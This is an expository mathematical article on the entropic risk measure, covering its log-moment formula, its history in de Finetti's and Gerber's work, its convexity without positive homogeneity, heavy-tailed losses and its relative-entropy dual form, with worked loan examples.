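# Entropic risk measures: exponential certainty equivalents, relative entropy penalties and the lack of positive homogeneity

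## What is a risk measure, and where does the entropic one come from?

A risk measure is a rule that assigns a single number to an uncertain financial result. If the number is an amount of capital, the rule is a monetary risk measure. Monetary risk measures are used to calculate regulatory capital under Basel III and IV, the international standards for banks, and under Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers (Mao and Wang, 2020). The entropic risk measure is a monetary risk measure that turns an uncertain loss L into the amount e_γ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], where E is the expected value, log is the natural logarithm and γ is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. Mathematicians and actuaries knew the formula decades before the modern axioms for risk measures appeared. It lacks positive homogeneity, a property included in the best-known set of those axioms,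 because doubling a position does not in general double the amount.

### Losses, acceptance sets and capital

Let L be the amount a position loses over a fixed period, so L = −100 is a gain of 100. Much of the literature uses the gain X = −L, which reverses many of the signs. We write every formula in terms of L, including those from sources that use X. All amounts are discounted, so we can ignore interest on the capital.

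A supervisor begins by deciding which positions a firm may hold without extra capital. These positions make up the acceptance set A. For any position, the capital requirement is the least sure amount m that makes it acceptable:

ρ(L) = inf{m : L − m ∈ A}.

Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, impose three weak conditions on the set A. It must be nonempty, it must not contain arbitrarily large sure losses, and if it contains a position, it must also contain every position that never does worse. The capital requirement can be negative, in which case the firm may take money out.

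A loan that loses 100 with probability 1%, and otherwise loses nothing, has an expected loss of 1. A supervisor who accepts any position with an expected loss of zero or less would therefore require capital of 1. One who accepts only positions that cannot lose money would require 100, and one who tolerates a 1% chance of a loss would require none. The capital differs only because each supervisor uses a different acceptance set A.

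The construction also works in reverse. Given a monetary risk measure ρ, the positions with ρ(L) ≤ 0 form an acceptance set, and the requirement defined by that set is ρ itself. Choosing a risk measure is therefore equivalent to choosing an acceptance set, apart from positions on the set's boundary.

### The axioms and how they fit together

Five properties recur throughout the subject. In the table L and M are any two losses on the same set of scenarios.

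| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M) if L ≤ M in every scenario | A position that never loses more needs no more capital |
| Cash additivity | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for every sure amount c | An extra sure loss of c adds exactly c to the requirement |
| Convexity | ρ(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(M) for λ between 0 and 1 | A mix of two positions needs at most the same mix of their requirements |
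| Subadditivity | ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M) | Two positions together need at most the sum of what they need apart |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for every λ above 0 | Scaling a position scales its requirement by the same factor |

A risk measure is monetary if it is monotone and cash additive. Any capital requirement defined from an acceptance set as above has both properties. A monetary risk measure that is also convex is called a convex risk measure, and a convex risk measure that is also positively homogeneous is called coherent. A risk measure is normalised if ρ(0) = 0, so that an empty position needs no capital.

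For a monetary risk measure, convexity follows from the weaker condition that a mix of two positions is never riskier than the riskier of the two. To see why, give each position exactly the capital it needs. The positions L − ρ(L) and M − ρ(M) then both have risk zero, so their mix has risk of at most zero. By cash additivity, we can take the two sure amounts outside ρ, which gives the convexity inequality.

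Föllmer and Knispel note that, for a normalised monetary measure with finite values, any two of convexity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply the third, which can be proved in a few lines.

If ρ is convex and positively homogeneous, then it is subadditive, because ρ(L + M) = 2ρ(½L + ½M) ≤ 2(½ρ(L) + ½ρ(M)) = ρ(L) + ρ(M).

If ρ is subadditive and positively homogeneous, then ρ(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ ρ(λL) + ρ((1 − λ)M) = λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(M), so ρ is convex.

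The remaining case, convexity with subadditivity, is the one that matters most for the entropic measure. Mixing L with the empty position gives ρ(λL) ≤ λρ(L) for λ between 0 and 1, because ρ(0) = 0. Now split L into the parts λL and (1 − λ)L:

ρ(L) ≤ ρ(λL) + ρ((1 − λ)L) ≤ λρ(L) + (1 − λ)ρ(L) = ρ(L).

The two ends are equal, so every step must be an equality, and ρ(λL) = λρ(L). For λ > 1, we get the same equation by applying this result to the larger position λL with the factor 1/λ, which shrinks it back to L.

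Convexity and subadditivity together imply positive homogeneity only if the measure is normalised, meaning ρ(0) = 0. For example, the rule ρ(L) = E[L] + 5 is monotone, cash-additive, convex and subadditive, but it assigns 2E[L] + 5 to a doubled position, where positive homogeneity would require 2E[L] + 10. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, state the result for monetary measures in general, which is slightly too broad. The entropic measure is normalised and convex but not positively homogeneous, so it cannot be subadditive, meaning that for some pairs of losses the requirement for the sum exceeds the sum of the requirements.

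### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk at level α is the least capital that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below α. In symbols, VaR_α(L) = inf{m : P(L > m) ≤ α}. Expected shortfall at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, or (1/α) times the integral of VaR_u(L) over u from 0 to α. For the loan above, value at risk at the 1% level is 0, because the chance of any loss is 1%. Expected shortfall at the same level is 100, because the worst 1% of cases are exactly the defaults. At the 5% level, value at risk is still 0 and expected shortfall is 20.

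Value at risk can penalise diversification. Föllmer and Weber show this with two events, each with a probability within the permitted level, whose union has a probability above it. Two independent loans of the kind just described are an example. Each alone has a value at risk of 0 at the 1% level, but the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the two together have a value at risk of 100. A bank that holds half of each loan therefore has a value at risk of 50, while a bank that puts the same money into a single loan has a value at risk of 0. Expected shortfall reverses this ranking, at 50.5 for the first bank and 100 for the second.

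Value at risk also fails to reflect the size of the loan's possible loss. If the loan lost a million instead of 100, its value at risk at the 1% level would still be 0. Both problems come from rare, large losses, for which capital matters most. They do not arise when losses are jointly normal. Value at risk then equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and Föllmer and Weber point out that it is convex at any level up to 50%.

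### Utility, certainty equivalents and relative entropy

A separate and much older tradition also reduces a gamble to one amount of money. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), Daniel Bernoulli argued that a valuation of a risk is valid only if it accounts for utility, the worth of a gain to the person who receives it. He took the mean utility of the possible outcomes and looked for the sum of money with the same utility. In modern terms, a person with utility function u ranks gambles by their expected utility, and the certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble. For a loss L, it is the sure loss c that solves u(−c) = E[u(−L)]. If u is concave, meaning that each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, c is at least the expected loss.

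Suppose a person with wealth of 200 has logarithmic utility and holds the loan from before. Expected utility is 0.99 log 200 + 0.01 log 100, which is the logarithm of about 198.62. The certainty equivalent is a sure loss of 1.38, against an expected loss of 1. If the person's wealth were 1,000, it would be only 1.05. This dependence on wealth violates cash additivity, though it is reasonable as psychology. Adding a sure gain of 800 to the poorer person's position lowers the certainty equivalent by 800.33 rather than 800. A capital requirement built on logarithmic utility would therefore depend on the holder's wealth.

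The word "entropic" comes from a different quantity, one that compares two probability models. The relative entropy of a model Q with respect to a reference model P is

H(Q|P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)],

where dQ/dP is the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P give to an outcome and E_Q is the expected value under Q. Let P be a fair coin and let Q be a coin that lands heads with probability 75%. Then

H(Q|P) = 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

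If the coin really is biased in this way, each toss adds on average 0.131, the relative entropy, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the biased model, so a hundred tosses add about 13. Relative entropy is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise. A coin that always lands heads has relative entropy log 2, or 0.693, from the fair one. If Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P, the relative entropy is infinite. Exchanging the fair and the biased coin changes the relative entropy from 0.131 to 0.144, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

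### From de Finetti to convex risk measures

The exponential formula came from a question about averages. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, describe a debate about means and certainty equivalents in which Andrei Kolmogorov, Bruno de Finetti and, in a sense, Frank Ramsey took part. In work published in 1931, which Cifarelli and Regazzini later surveyed, de Finetti asked what form a mean must take to satisfy three conditions. The mean of a sure amount must be that amount, shifting probability towards higher values must raise the mean, and replacing part of a distribution with another part that has the same mean must leave the overall mean unchanged (associativity). Any such mean must equal φ⁻¹(E[φ(L)]) for some continuous, strictly increasing function φ, which is the formula for a certainty equivalent.

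De Finetti then asked which of these means shift and scale with the outcomes. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the mean only if φ is linear or exponential. An exponential φ with a positive exponent, applied to losses, gives the entropic risk measure. Multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the mean by the same constant only if φ is a power or a logarithm. Only the arithmetic mean has both properties. So within de Finetti's class, the only measure that is both cash-additive and positively homogeneous is the expected loss, which is risk-neutral. Expected shortfall has both properties and reflects risk aversion, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not associative.

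Insurance mathematicians reached the same formula by pricing policies. In *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* (1974), Hans Gerber supposed that an insurer with utility function u, where u(0) = 0, charges for a claim S the premium P that solves E[u(P − S)] = 0. This premium makes the insurer indifferent between taking on the risk and declining it. With the exponential utility u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a, the solution is P = (1/a) log E[exp(aS)]. This is e_a(S) with no change of sign, because a claim is a loss to the insurer. Actuaries already knew about exponential utility, and Gerber referred readers to a fuller treatment from 1964 by the Italian author C. de Ferra. Gerber proved that premiums of this type add up across independent risks only if the utility is linear or exponential.

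One alternative was to charge the expected claim plus a multiple of its variance, but Gerber gave an example in which this premium exceeds the largest possible claim. If the claim is 0 or 10 with equal probability and the multiple is 0.3, the premium is 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 12.5. A normalised monetary measure never exceeds the largest possible loss, but the variance rule can because it is not monotone.

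Deprez and Gerber (1985) then studied convex premium rules as a class in *On convex principles of premium calculation*. Föllmer and Knispel recognise these rules as convex risk measures up to a change of sign, but the 1985 paper did not yet describe each one as a worst case over probability models. In robust statistics, Peter Huber had meanwhile defined what are now called coherent risk measures under the name "upper expectations", and had proved the worst-case description for a finite set of scenarios.

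Finance researchers took up risk measures late, mostly because they were dissatisfied with value at risk. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four desirable properties (monotonicity, cash additivity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity) and examined existing margin rules and quantile methods against them. In a talk with the same title, David Heath also objected that value at risk does not let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. Heath co-wrote the 1999 paper with three others and soon helped loosen its axioms.

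Heath (2000), Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, and Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, independently proposed convex risk measures. These keep monotonicity and cash additivity but replace subadditivity and positive homogeneity with the weaker condition of convexity. Föllmer and Schied wanted to allow for risk that grows faster than the size of a position, for instance because a very large position is hard to sell. They also wanted to account for limits on trading. If a firm may buy only so much of a hedge, it cannot always double the hedge when its position doubles, so a capital requirement that was coherent before hedging is only convex after it.

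Föllmer and Schied give the example of a supervisor who accepts a position if E[exp(L)] is at most 1. The capital requirement is then log E[exp(L)], the entropic measure with γ = 1. They showed that the penalty on each alternative model in this case is its relative entropy, and noted that the identity behind the result was already well known.

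## How does the log-moment formula turn a loss into an amount of capital?

In Föllmer and Schied's example, γ is 1. For any risk aversion γ above 0, the supervisor accepts a position with loss L if E[exp(γL)] is at most 1. The exponential gives each outcome a weight, which is 1 for breaking even, more for losses and less for gains. With γ = 0.01, a loss of 100 has a weight of 2.72 and a gain of 100 has a weight of 0.37. So a position is acceptable if its average weight is no higher than the weight of breaking even.

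### From the acceptance rule to the formula

Adding a sure amount m to a position changes the loss from L to L − m. The new position is acceptable if

E[exp(γ(L − m))] = exp(−γm) E[exp(γL)] ≤ 1.

The factor exp(−γm) comes out of the expected value because m is certain. Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives m ≥ (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]. The least such m is the capital requirement:

e_γ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)].

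As a function of γ, E[exp(γL)] is the moment generating function of L, hence the name "log-moment formula".

With γ = 0.01, the loan that loses 100 with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing has an average weight of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.7183 = 1.01718. The logarithm of this average is 0.01704, and dividing by 0.01 gives a capital requirement of 1.70, compared with an expected loss of 1. With this capital, the position gains 1.70 in 99% of cases and loses 98.30 in the rest, and its average weight is exactly 1. The capital makes the loan acceptable on average, by the supervisor's weights, but would pay for only a small part of the loss in an actual default.

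The rule does limit how likely large losses can be. Since weights are never negative, the outcomes in which L is at least x contribute at least P(L ≥ x) exp(γx) to the average. This gives a lower bound on the requirement:

e_γ(L) ≥ x − (1/γ) log(1/P(L ≥ x)) for every x.

If the position is acceptable, the left side is at most zero, so the probability of losing x or more is at most exp(−γx). With γ = 0.01, this bound is 37% for a loss of 100 and about 1 in 22,000 for a loss of 1,000. A position with an even chance of losing 100 is therefore unacceptable, however much it might gain. The loss alone contributes 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 to the average weight.

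Gerber found a similar meaning for γ in ruin theory. An insurer that always charges the exponential premium keeps its probability of ruin below exp(−γx), where x is its initial surplus. With γ = 0.01, a surplus of 461 is enough to keep the probability of ruin below 1%.

### Exponential utility and existing wealth

The acceptance rule can also be written in terms of expected utility. Let u(x) = 1 − exp(−γx) be the utility of a gain x. Then E[exp(γL)] ≤ 1 is equivalent to E[u(−L)] ≥ 0 = u(0), so the supervisor accepts exactly those positions that are at least as good as holding nothing. The certainty equivalent c solves u(−c) = E[u(−L)], which for this utility becomes exp(γc) = E[exp(γL)], so c = e_γ(L). A person with this utility and γ = 0.01 would pay up to 1.70 to get rid of the loan.

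If the person already has sure wealth w, the equation becomes u(w − c) = E[u(w − L)], or

exp(−γw) exp(γc) = exp(−γw) E[exp(γL)].

The factor exp(−γw) cancels, so c does not depend on w. Economists measure risk aversion at wealth x by −u″(x)/u′(x), which for this utility equals γ at every x. They call this constant absolute risk aversion. In *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) give it as a reason the entropic measure is widely used. Constant absolute risk aversion suits a capital rule, which should not depend on who holds the position, better than it suits the choices of people whose wealth changes.

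Other utility functions behave like the exponential one when the risk is small. Gerber observed in *A Remark on the Principle of Zero Utility* that the premium for a small risk is approximately its expected value plus half the local risk aversion times its variance. Under logarithmic utility, risk aversion at wealth x is 1/x, or 0.001 for a person with 1,000. That person's certainty equivalent for the loan is 1.05, and the entropic measure with γ = 0.001 also gives 1.05. At a wealth of 200, the two results differ more (1.38 under logarithmic utility and 1.29 under the entropic measure with γ = 0.005), because a default would cost half the person's wealth.

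### Mean, variance and higher cumulants

The logarithm of the moment generating function has the expansion

log E[exp(γL)] = κ₁γ + κ₂γ²/2 + κ₃γ³/6 + …

where the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the cumulants of L. The first is the mean, the second is the variance and the third is the expected cube of L − E[L], which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of losses. Dividing by γ gives

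e_γ(L) = E[L] + (γ/2) Var(L) + (γ²/6) κ₃ + …

For the loan, the variance is 99 and κ₃ is 9,702. The first five terms are 1, 0.495, 0.162, 0.039 and 0.007, which add up to 1.70. The expansion is useful only if γ is small compared with the size of the loss. For this loan, it converges only if γ is below about 0.056, although the formula has a finite value for every γ.

The third term distinguishes positions that have the same mean and variance. Suppose a second position loses 2 with probability 99% and gains 98 with probability 1%. Like the loan, it has a mean loss of 1 and a variance of 99, but its long tail is on the side of gains. Its capital requirement is 1.37, compared with 1.70 for the loan. A normally distributed loss with the same mean and variance requires 1.495.

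In the normal case the expansion stops after the variance. Let L have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of exp(γL) is the integral of exp(γx) against the normal density, and completing the square in the exponent gives

γx − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = γμ + γ²σ²/2 − (x − μ − γσ²)²/(2σ²).

The last term belongs to another normal density, centred at μ + γσ², which integrates to 1. What remains is E[exp(γL)] = exp(γμ + γ²σ²/2), so that

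e_γ(L) = μ + (γ/2)σ².

This is exactly the old actuarial rule of charging the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Outside the normal case, the rule and the formula can give very different amounts. For Gerber's claim of 0 or 10, the variance rule gave a premium of 12.5, while the exponential premium with the corresponding γ of 0.6 is 8.85.

### How the requirement changes with γ

The table gives the requirement for the loan at several values of γ, along with the approximation that uses only the mean and variance.

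| Risk aversion γ | Risk tolerance 1/γ | e_γ(L) | Mean + (γ/2) variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 18.12 | 3.48 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53.99 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 95.39 | 50.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.54 | 496.00 |

The requirement always rises with γ unless the loss is certain. To prove this, take β > γ. The function that raises a positive number to the power β/γ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

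(E[exp(γL)])^(β/γ) ≤ E[exp(βL)].

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives e_γ(L) ≤ e_β(L). The power is strictly convex, so equality holds only if L is constant.

Gerber's original proof of the same result uses e′, the derivative of e_γ(L) with respect to γ, which also shows how fast the requirement rises. The quantity γ²e′ is zero at γ = 0, and its own derivative is γ times the variance of L under the tilted model, which reweights each outcome in proportion to exp(γL). Since a variance cannot be negative, neither can e′. At γ = 0 the slope is half the ordinary variance, which agrees with the second term of the expansion.

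As γ falls to 0, the requirement approaches the expected loss, because log E[exp(γL)] is zero at γ = 0 and has slope E[L] there. This argument works only if E[exp(γL)] is finite for some positive γ.

As γ grows, the requirement approaches the largest possible loss. It can't exceed that loss, because the average of exp(γL) can't exceed its largest value. If L is at least x with positive probability p, the lower bound above shows that e_γ(L) is at least x − (1/γ) log(1/p), and the second term vanishes as γ grows. For the loan, x = 100 and p = 0.01, so the requirement is at least 100 − 4.61/γ. At γ = 0.1 this bound is 53.95, close to the actual 53.99. If there is no largest loss, the requirement grows without limit.

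The choice of γ therefore strongly affects the requirement. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the requirement for the loan by more than thirty. Since γ is measured in units of one over money, an institution that changes its accounts from euros to cents must divide γ by 100 to keep the same requirement.

### Convexity and additivity over independent losses

The entropic measure is monotone because the exponential and the logarithm are both increasing, and it is cash additive because a sure amount factors out of the expected value. Convexity takes slightly more work. It follows from Hölder's inequality, which for nonnegative random amounts A and B and any λ between 0 and 1 is

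E[A^λ B^(1−λ)] ≤ E[A]^λ E[B]^(1−λ).

If A and B both have mean 1, the inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean A^λ B^(1−λ) is never more than the weighted arithmetic mean λA + (1 − λ)B, whose expected value is 1. Dividing A and B by their means reduces the general case to this one. Now put A = exp(γL) and B = exp(γM):

E[exp(γ(λL + (1 − λ)M))] ≤ E[exp(γL)]^λ E[exp(γM)]^(1−λ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives e_γ(λL + (1 − λ)M) ≤ λe_γ(L) + (1 − λ)e_γ(M), so e_γ is convex. For λ strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only if L and M differ by a constant. A bank that holds half of each of two independent loans like the one above needs 1.29 of capital, while a bank that holds one whole loan needs 1.70.

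Föllmer and Weber point out that if a supervisor accepts positions whose expected utility reaches some threshold under a strictly concave utility function, the resulting risk measure is convex but not coherent. The lack of positive homogeneity therefore extends beyond the exponential case.

Additivity over independent losses is peculiar to the exponential and linear cases, as Gerber proved for premiums. If L and M are independent, so are exp(γL) and exp(γM), and the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values:

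e_γ(L + M) = (1/γ) log(E[exp(γL)] E[exp(γM)]) = e_γ(L) + e_γ(M).

Two independent loans together require capital of 3.41, twice the requirement for one, so pooling independent loans does not reduce the capital per loan. If the losses are dependent, the expected exponential of the total loss does not factor into a product of one term per loan, and the requirement for the total can be higher or lower than the sum of the individual requirements.

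### Two other ways to write the same amount

The entropic measure, whose acceptance rule is E[exp(γL)] ≤ 1, is a shortfall risk measure. Let ℓ be an increasing convex function that measures how bad each loss is, and let r be the highest average badness that the supervisor tolerates. The shortfall risk measure is the least capital m with E[ℓ(L − m)] ≤ r. Taking ℓ(x) = exp(γx) and r = 1 gives the entropic measure. With the same ℓ, a different r only subtracts the constant (1/γ) log r from every requirement.

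Other choices of ℓ can give very different answers. If ℓ counts only losses beyond the capital, at face value, and the supervisor tolerates an average uncovered loss of 0.5, then the loan needs capital of 50, because 0.01 × (100 − 50) = 0.5. In general, a supervisor has to solve E[ℓ(L − m)] = r for m numerically, and Föllmer and Knispel mention random root-finding methods for this. When ℓ is exponential, m factors out of the expectation and the solution is explicit.

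The second form begins with a choice about when to pay. Suppose a firm can set aside cash m now, and any loss L − m that this does not cover incurs a penalty. The optimized certainty equivalent is the lowest total cost the firm can achieve. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, showed that this idea, which they had introduced in 1986, produces a wide family of convex risk measures. With the penalty (exp(γx) − 1)/γ on an uncovered loss x, it is the entropic measure:

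e_γ(L) = min over m of { m + E[(exp(γ(L − m)) − 1)/γ] }.

The derivative of the cost with respect to m is 1 − exp(−γm) E[exp(γL)], which is zero at m = e_γ(L). At this m, E[exp(γ(L − m))] is 1, so the expected penalty is zero and the total cost is just m. The capital requirement e_γ(L) is therefore both the best amount to set aside and the total cost.

For the loan, the cost is 1.718 with nothing set aside, 1.706 with 1 set aside, 1.704 with 1.70 and 1.757 with 5. The cost changes little near the minimum, but setting aside the full 100 raises it to 37.4. The penalty is negative when the cash exceeds the loss, so unused cash is worth something, though less than its face value.

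In *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) compare this penalty with others. For expected shortfall at level α, the penalty is 1/α times the uncovered loss, with no credit for unused cash. The best m is then value at risk, and the minimum cost is expected shortfall. At the 5% level, a firm with the loan would set nothing aside, and its cost would be 20. With the penalty x + (γ/2)x², the best m is the expected loss, and the cost is the mean plus γ/2 times the variance.

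This quadratic penalty is the Taylor series of the exponential penalty cut off after the quadratic term, which is why the variance rule can go wrong. The exponential penalty always falls as gains grow, but the quadratic penalty rises once gains exceed 1/γ, so a larger gain can increase the measured risk.

Choosing the best m also makes the cost cash additive, which the expected penalty alone is not. With nothing set aside, the expected penalty for the loan is 1.72, and an extra sure loss of 10 raises it by 10.70 rather than by exactly 10. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, describes the minimum over m as the largest cash-additive function that never exceeds the expected penalty. This form is also useful in computation because, as Blier-Wong and colleagues note, a firm minimising its risk can choose its positions and m together and estimate the cost by averaging over scenarios.

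### Losses for which the requirement is infinite

All of this assumes that E[exp(γL)] is finite. It is infinite if log(1/P(L ≥ x)) grows more slowly than γx. The acceptance rule's lower bound on capital, x − (1/γ) log(1/P(L ≥ x)), then increases without limit as x grows, so no finite amount of capital is enough.

A Pareto loss exceeds x with probability P = (θ/x)^a, for x above some minimum θ. Then log(1/P) = a log(x/θ), which grows far more slowly than x, so the capital requirement is infinite for every γ, however small. The requirement is also infinite for a lognormal loss (one whose logarithm is normal), because log(1/P) grows roughly like the square of log x. Scaling a Pareto loss down does not make the requirement finite, since a thousandth of a Pareto loss is still a Pareto loss. In Gerber's terms, such risks are uninsurable.

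These distributions are common in practice. *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) deals with losses from failures such as fraud or system breakdowns, which managers expect to be rare but very large. It states that the moment generating function is finite for some positive γ if and only if the probability of a loss above x is at most M exp(−tx) for some positive numbers M and t. Heavy-tailed models of operational losses fail this condition.

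Some losses fall between the normal and the heavy-tailed cases, and their capital requirement is finite only if γ is small enough. Sadana and colleagues use a gamma-distributed insurance loss with shape 10 and scale 0.24, which has a mean of 2.4. The entropic premium is −(10/γ) log(1 − 0.24γ), which is 2.74 at γ = 1, 3.27 at γ = 2 and 8.05 at γ = 4. The premium is infinite when γ is 1/0.24 (about 4.17) or more.

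| Distribution of the loss | Entropic measure | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded or normal | Finite for every γ | Finite |
| Exponential or gamma with scale s | Finite only for γ below 1/s | Finite |
| Lognormal | Infinite for every γ | Finite |
| Pareto with a above 1 | Infinite for every γ | Finite |
| Pareto with a at most 1 | Infinite for every γ | Infinite |

Expected shortfall needs only a finite mean, because it averages losses rather than their exponentials. For a Pareto loss with θ = 1 and a = 2, the mean is 2 and expected shortfall at the 1% level is 20. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Convex risk measures are then infinite too, so one has to use a non-convex measure such as value at risk (*Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation*, 2020).

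If losses have an upper limit, such as the maximum payout in an insurance contract, the entropic requirement is finite, but it may depend mostly on that limit. Suppose a contract caps the Pareto loss just described at 10,000, which the loss reaches with a probability of one in a hundred million. With γ = 0.01, the lower bound gives a requirement of at least 10,000 − 100 × log(10⁸), or 8,158, while expected shortfall at the 1% level would be slightly below 20.

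Infinite values also make it harder to choose the set of losses on which to define the measure. The obvious set contains every L for which E[exp(γL)] is finite, but *Financial Resilience Evaluation* (2026) notes that it need not be a vector space, because sums and multiples of its members may lie outside it. For example, with γ = 0.01, an exponentially distributed loss with mean 60 needs capital of 91.6, while twice that loss needs an infinite amount.

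Mathematicians therefore often use a smaller set, an Orlicz heart, which here consists of all L for which E[exp(c|L|)] is finite for every positive c. Because c can be any size, doubling a loss in the set, reversing its sign or adding another member gives a loss that is also in the set. Cheridito and Li (2009), in *Risk Measures on Orlicz Hearts*, extended the theory of risk measures from bounded losses to Orlicz hearts. The entropic measure is finite on all of this set, which includes bounded and normal losses. Exponential and gamma losses are not in it, although their capital requirement is finite when γ is small.

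## Why is the same amount a worst case penalised by relative entropy?

The formula (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] uses a single probability model, P, and takes its probabilities at face value. There is another way to reach the same amount, which treats P as only a best guess. For each alternative model Q, take the expected loss under Q and subtract a penalty proportional to the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. The entropic risk measure is the highest amount that any model gives:

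e_γ(L) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − (1/γ) H(Q|P) }.

This is the dual form of the measure. Physicists call the identity the Gibbs variational principle, and probabilists name it after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan.

For the loan that loses 100 with probability 1%, an alternative model changes only the default probability. With γ = 0.01, the penalty is 100 times the relative entropy.

| Default probability under Q | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
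|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.01 | −1.01 |
| 1% (the model P) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2.00 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| 2.67% | 2.67 | 0.97 | 1.70 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 4.13 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 14.45 | −4.45 |
| 100% | 100.00 | 460.52 | −360.52 |

The highest value of the expected loss minus the penalty is 1.70, the capital requirement found earlier. Close to P, the penalty grows with the square of the change in default probability, while the expected loss grows in proportion to the change. So unless the loss is certain, some model near P gives a larger difference than P itself.

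### The proof and the tilted model

The proof only needs the fact that relative entropy is never negative. Föllmer (2026), in *Entropic Risk Measures on Wiener Space*, derives this from Jensen's inequality. The function h(x) = x log x is strictly convex, so

H(Q|P) = E[h(dQ/dP)] ≥ h(E[dQ/dP]) = h(1) = 0,

with equality only if dQ/dP is constant, which means Q = P.

Now let Q* be the tilted model. Its density is dQ*/dP = exp(γL)/E[exp(γL)], and the logarithm of this density is γL − γe_γ(L). For any model Q with finite relative entropy,

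log(dQ/dP) = log(dQ/dQ*) + γL − γe_γ(L).

Taking expected values under Q and rearranging gives

E_Q[L] − (1/γ)H(Q|P) = e_γ(L) − (1/γ)H(Q|Q*).

The last term is never negative, so no model gives more than e_γ(L), and the tilted model attains this value. Every other model falls short by its relative entropy from the tilted model, divided by γ. For the model with a 5% default probability, the shortfall is 0.83.

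In the loan's case, the weight on default is 2.718 and the average weight is 1.01718, so the tilted default probability is 0.01 × 2.718/1.01718 = 2.67%. The relative entropy is

0.0267 log(0.0267/0.01) + 0.9733 log(0.9733/0.99) = 0.0097,

which gives the penalty of 0.97. A higher γ makes departures from P cheaper. At γ = 0.05, the tilted default probability is 60%, and the requirement of 18.12 is an expected loss of 59.99 less a penalty of 41.87.

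For a normal loss with mean μ and variance σ², tilting moves the mean to μ + γσ² and does not change the variance. The relative entropy between the two normal models is γ²σ²/2, and dividing it by γ gives a penalty of γσ²/2. This penalty offsets half of the increase in the expected loss, leaving μ + γσ²/2.

Textbooks usually state the dual form for bounded losses, but Föllmer notes that it holds whenever e_γ(L) is finite. If the loss is unbounded, the tilted model may not attain the supremum. For example, if the loss has a density proportional to exp(−γx)/x² for x above 1, e_γ(L) is finite, but the tilted density is proportional to 1/x², so its mean and relative entropy are both infinite. Other models come arbitrarily close to the supremum without reaching it.

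The dual form also explains why the requirement is infinite for heavy-tailed losses. Take the Pareto loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 2. An alternative model moves one thousandth of the probability to losses above a million, keeping their relative likelihoods. The expected loss rises to about 2,002, but the relative entropy is at most 0.028. With γ = 0.01, the penalty is less than 3. Raising the threshold further can make the expected loss arbitrarily large, with a comparatively small increase in the penalty.

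### Penalties for convex risk measures in general

Other convex risk measures have a dual form too, with a different penalty. Föllmer and Knispel write it as

ρ(L) = sup over Q of { E_Q[L] − α(Q) },

where the penalty function α may be infinite for some models. Any such formula defines a convex risk measure, provided ρ(0) is finite. For a fixed Q, the amount in braces is monotone, cash additive and convex in L, and taking the supremum preserves all three properties.

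The converse begins with a particular choice of penalty, the highest expected loss under Q of any acceptable position:

α_min(Q) = sup{ E_Q[L] : ρ(L) ≤ 0 }.

Since L − ρ(L) is acceptable, its expected loss under every Q is at most α_min(Q). Therefore ρ(L) is at least E_Q[L] − α_min(Q) for every Q.

Some models come close to equality. If an amount m is below ρ(L), the position L − m is not acceptable, so a hyperplane separates it from the acceptance set, which is convex. With finitely many scenarios, the hyperplane is given by one weight per scenario. None of the weights is negative, because an acceptable position stays acceptable when its losses fall. After rescaling, the weights form a probability model Q under which L − m has a higher expected loss than any acceptable position. Then E_Q[L] − α_min(Q) > m, and since m can be arbitrarily close to ρ(L), the supremum equals ρ(L).

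Barrieu and El Karoui (2018) explain in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures* that, with infinitely many scenarios, the theorem's maximum always exists for bounded losses, but the "model" that attains it may have probabilities that add up correctly only over finitely many events. Using only ordinary probability models requires a continuity condition, meaning that if a sequence of losses rises towards L, their requirements must rise towards ρ(L). The entropic measure satisfies this condition.

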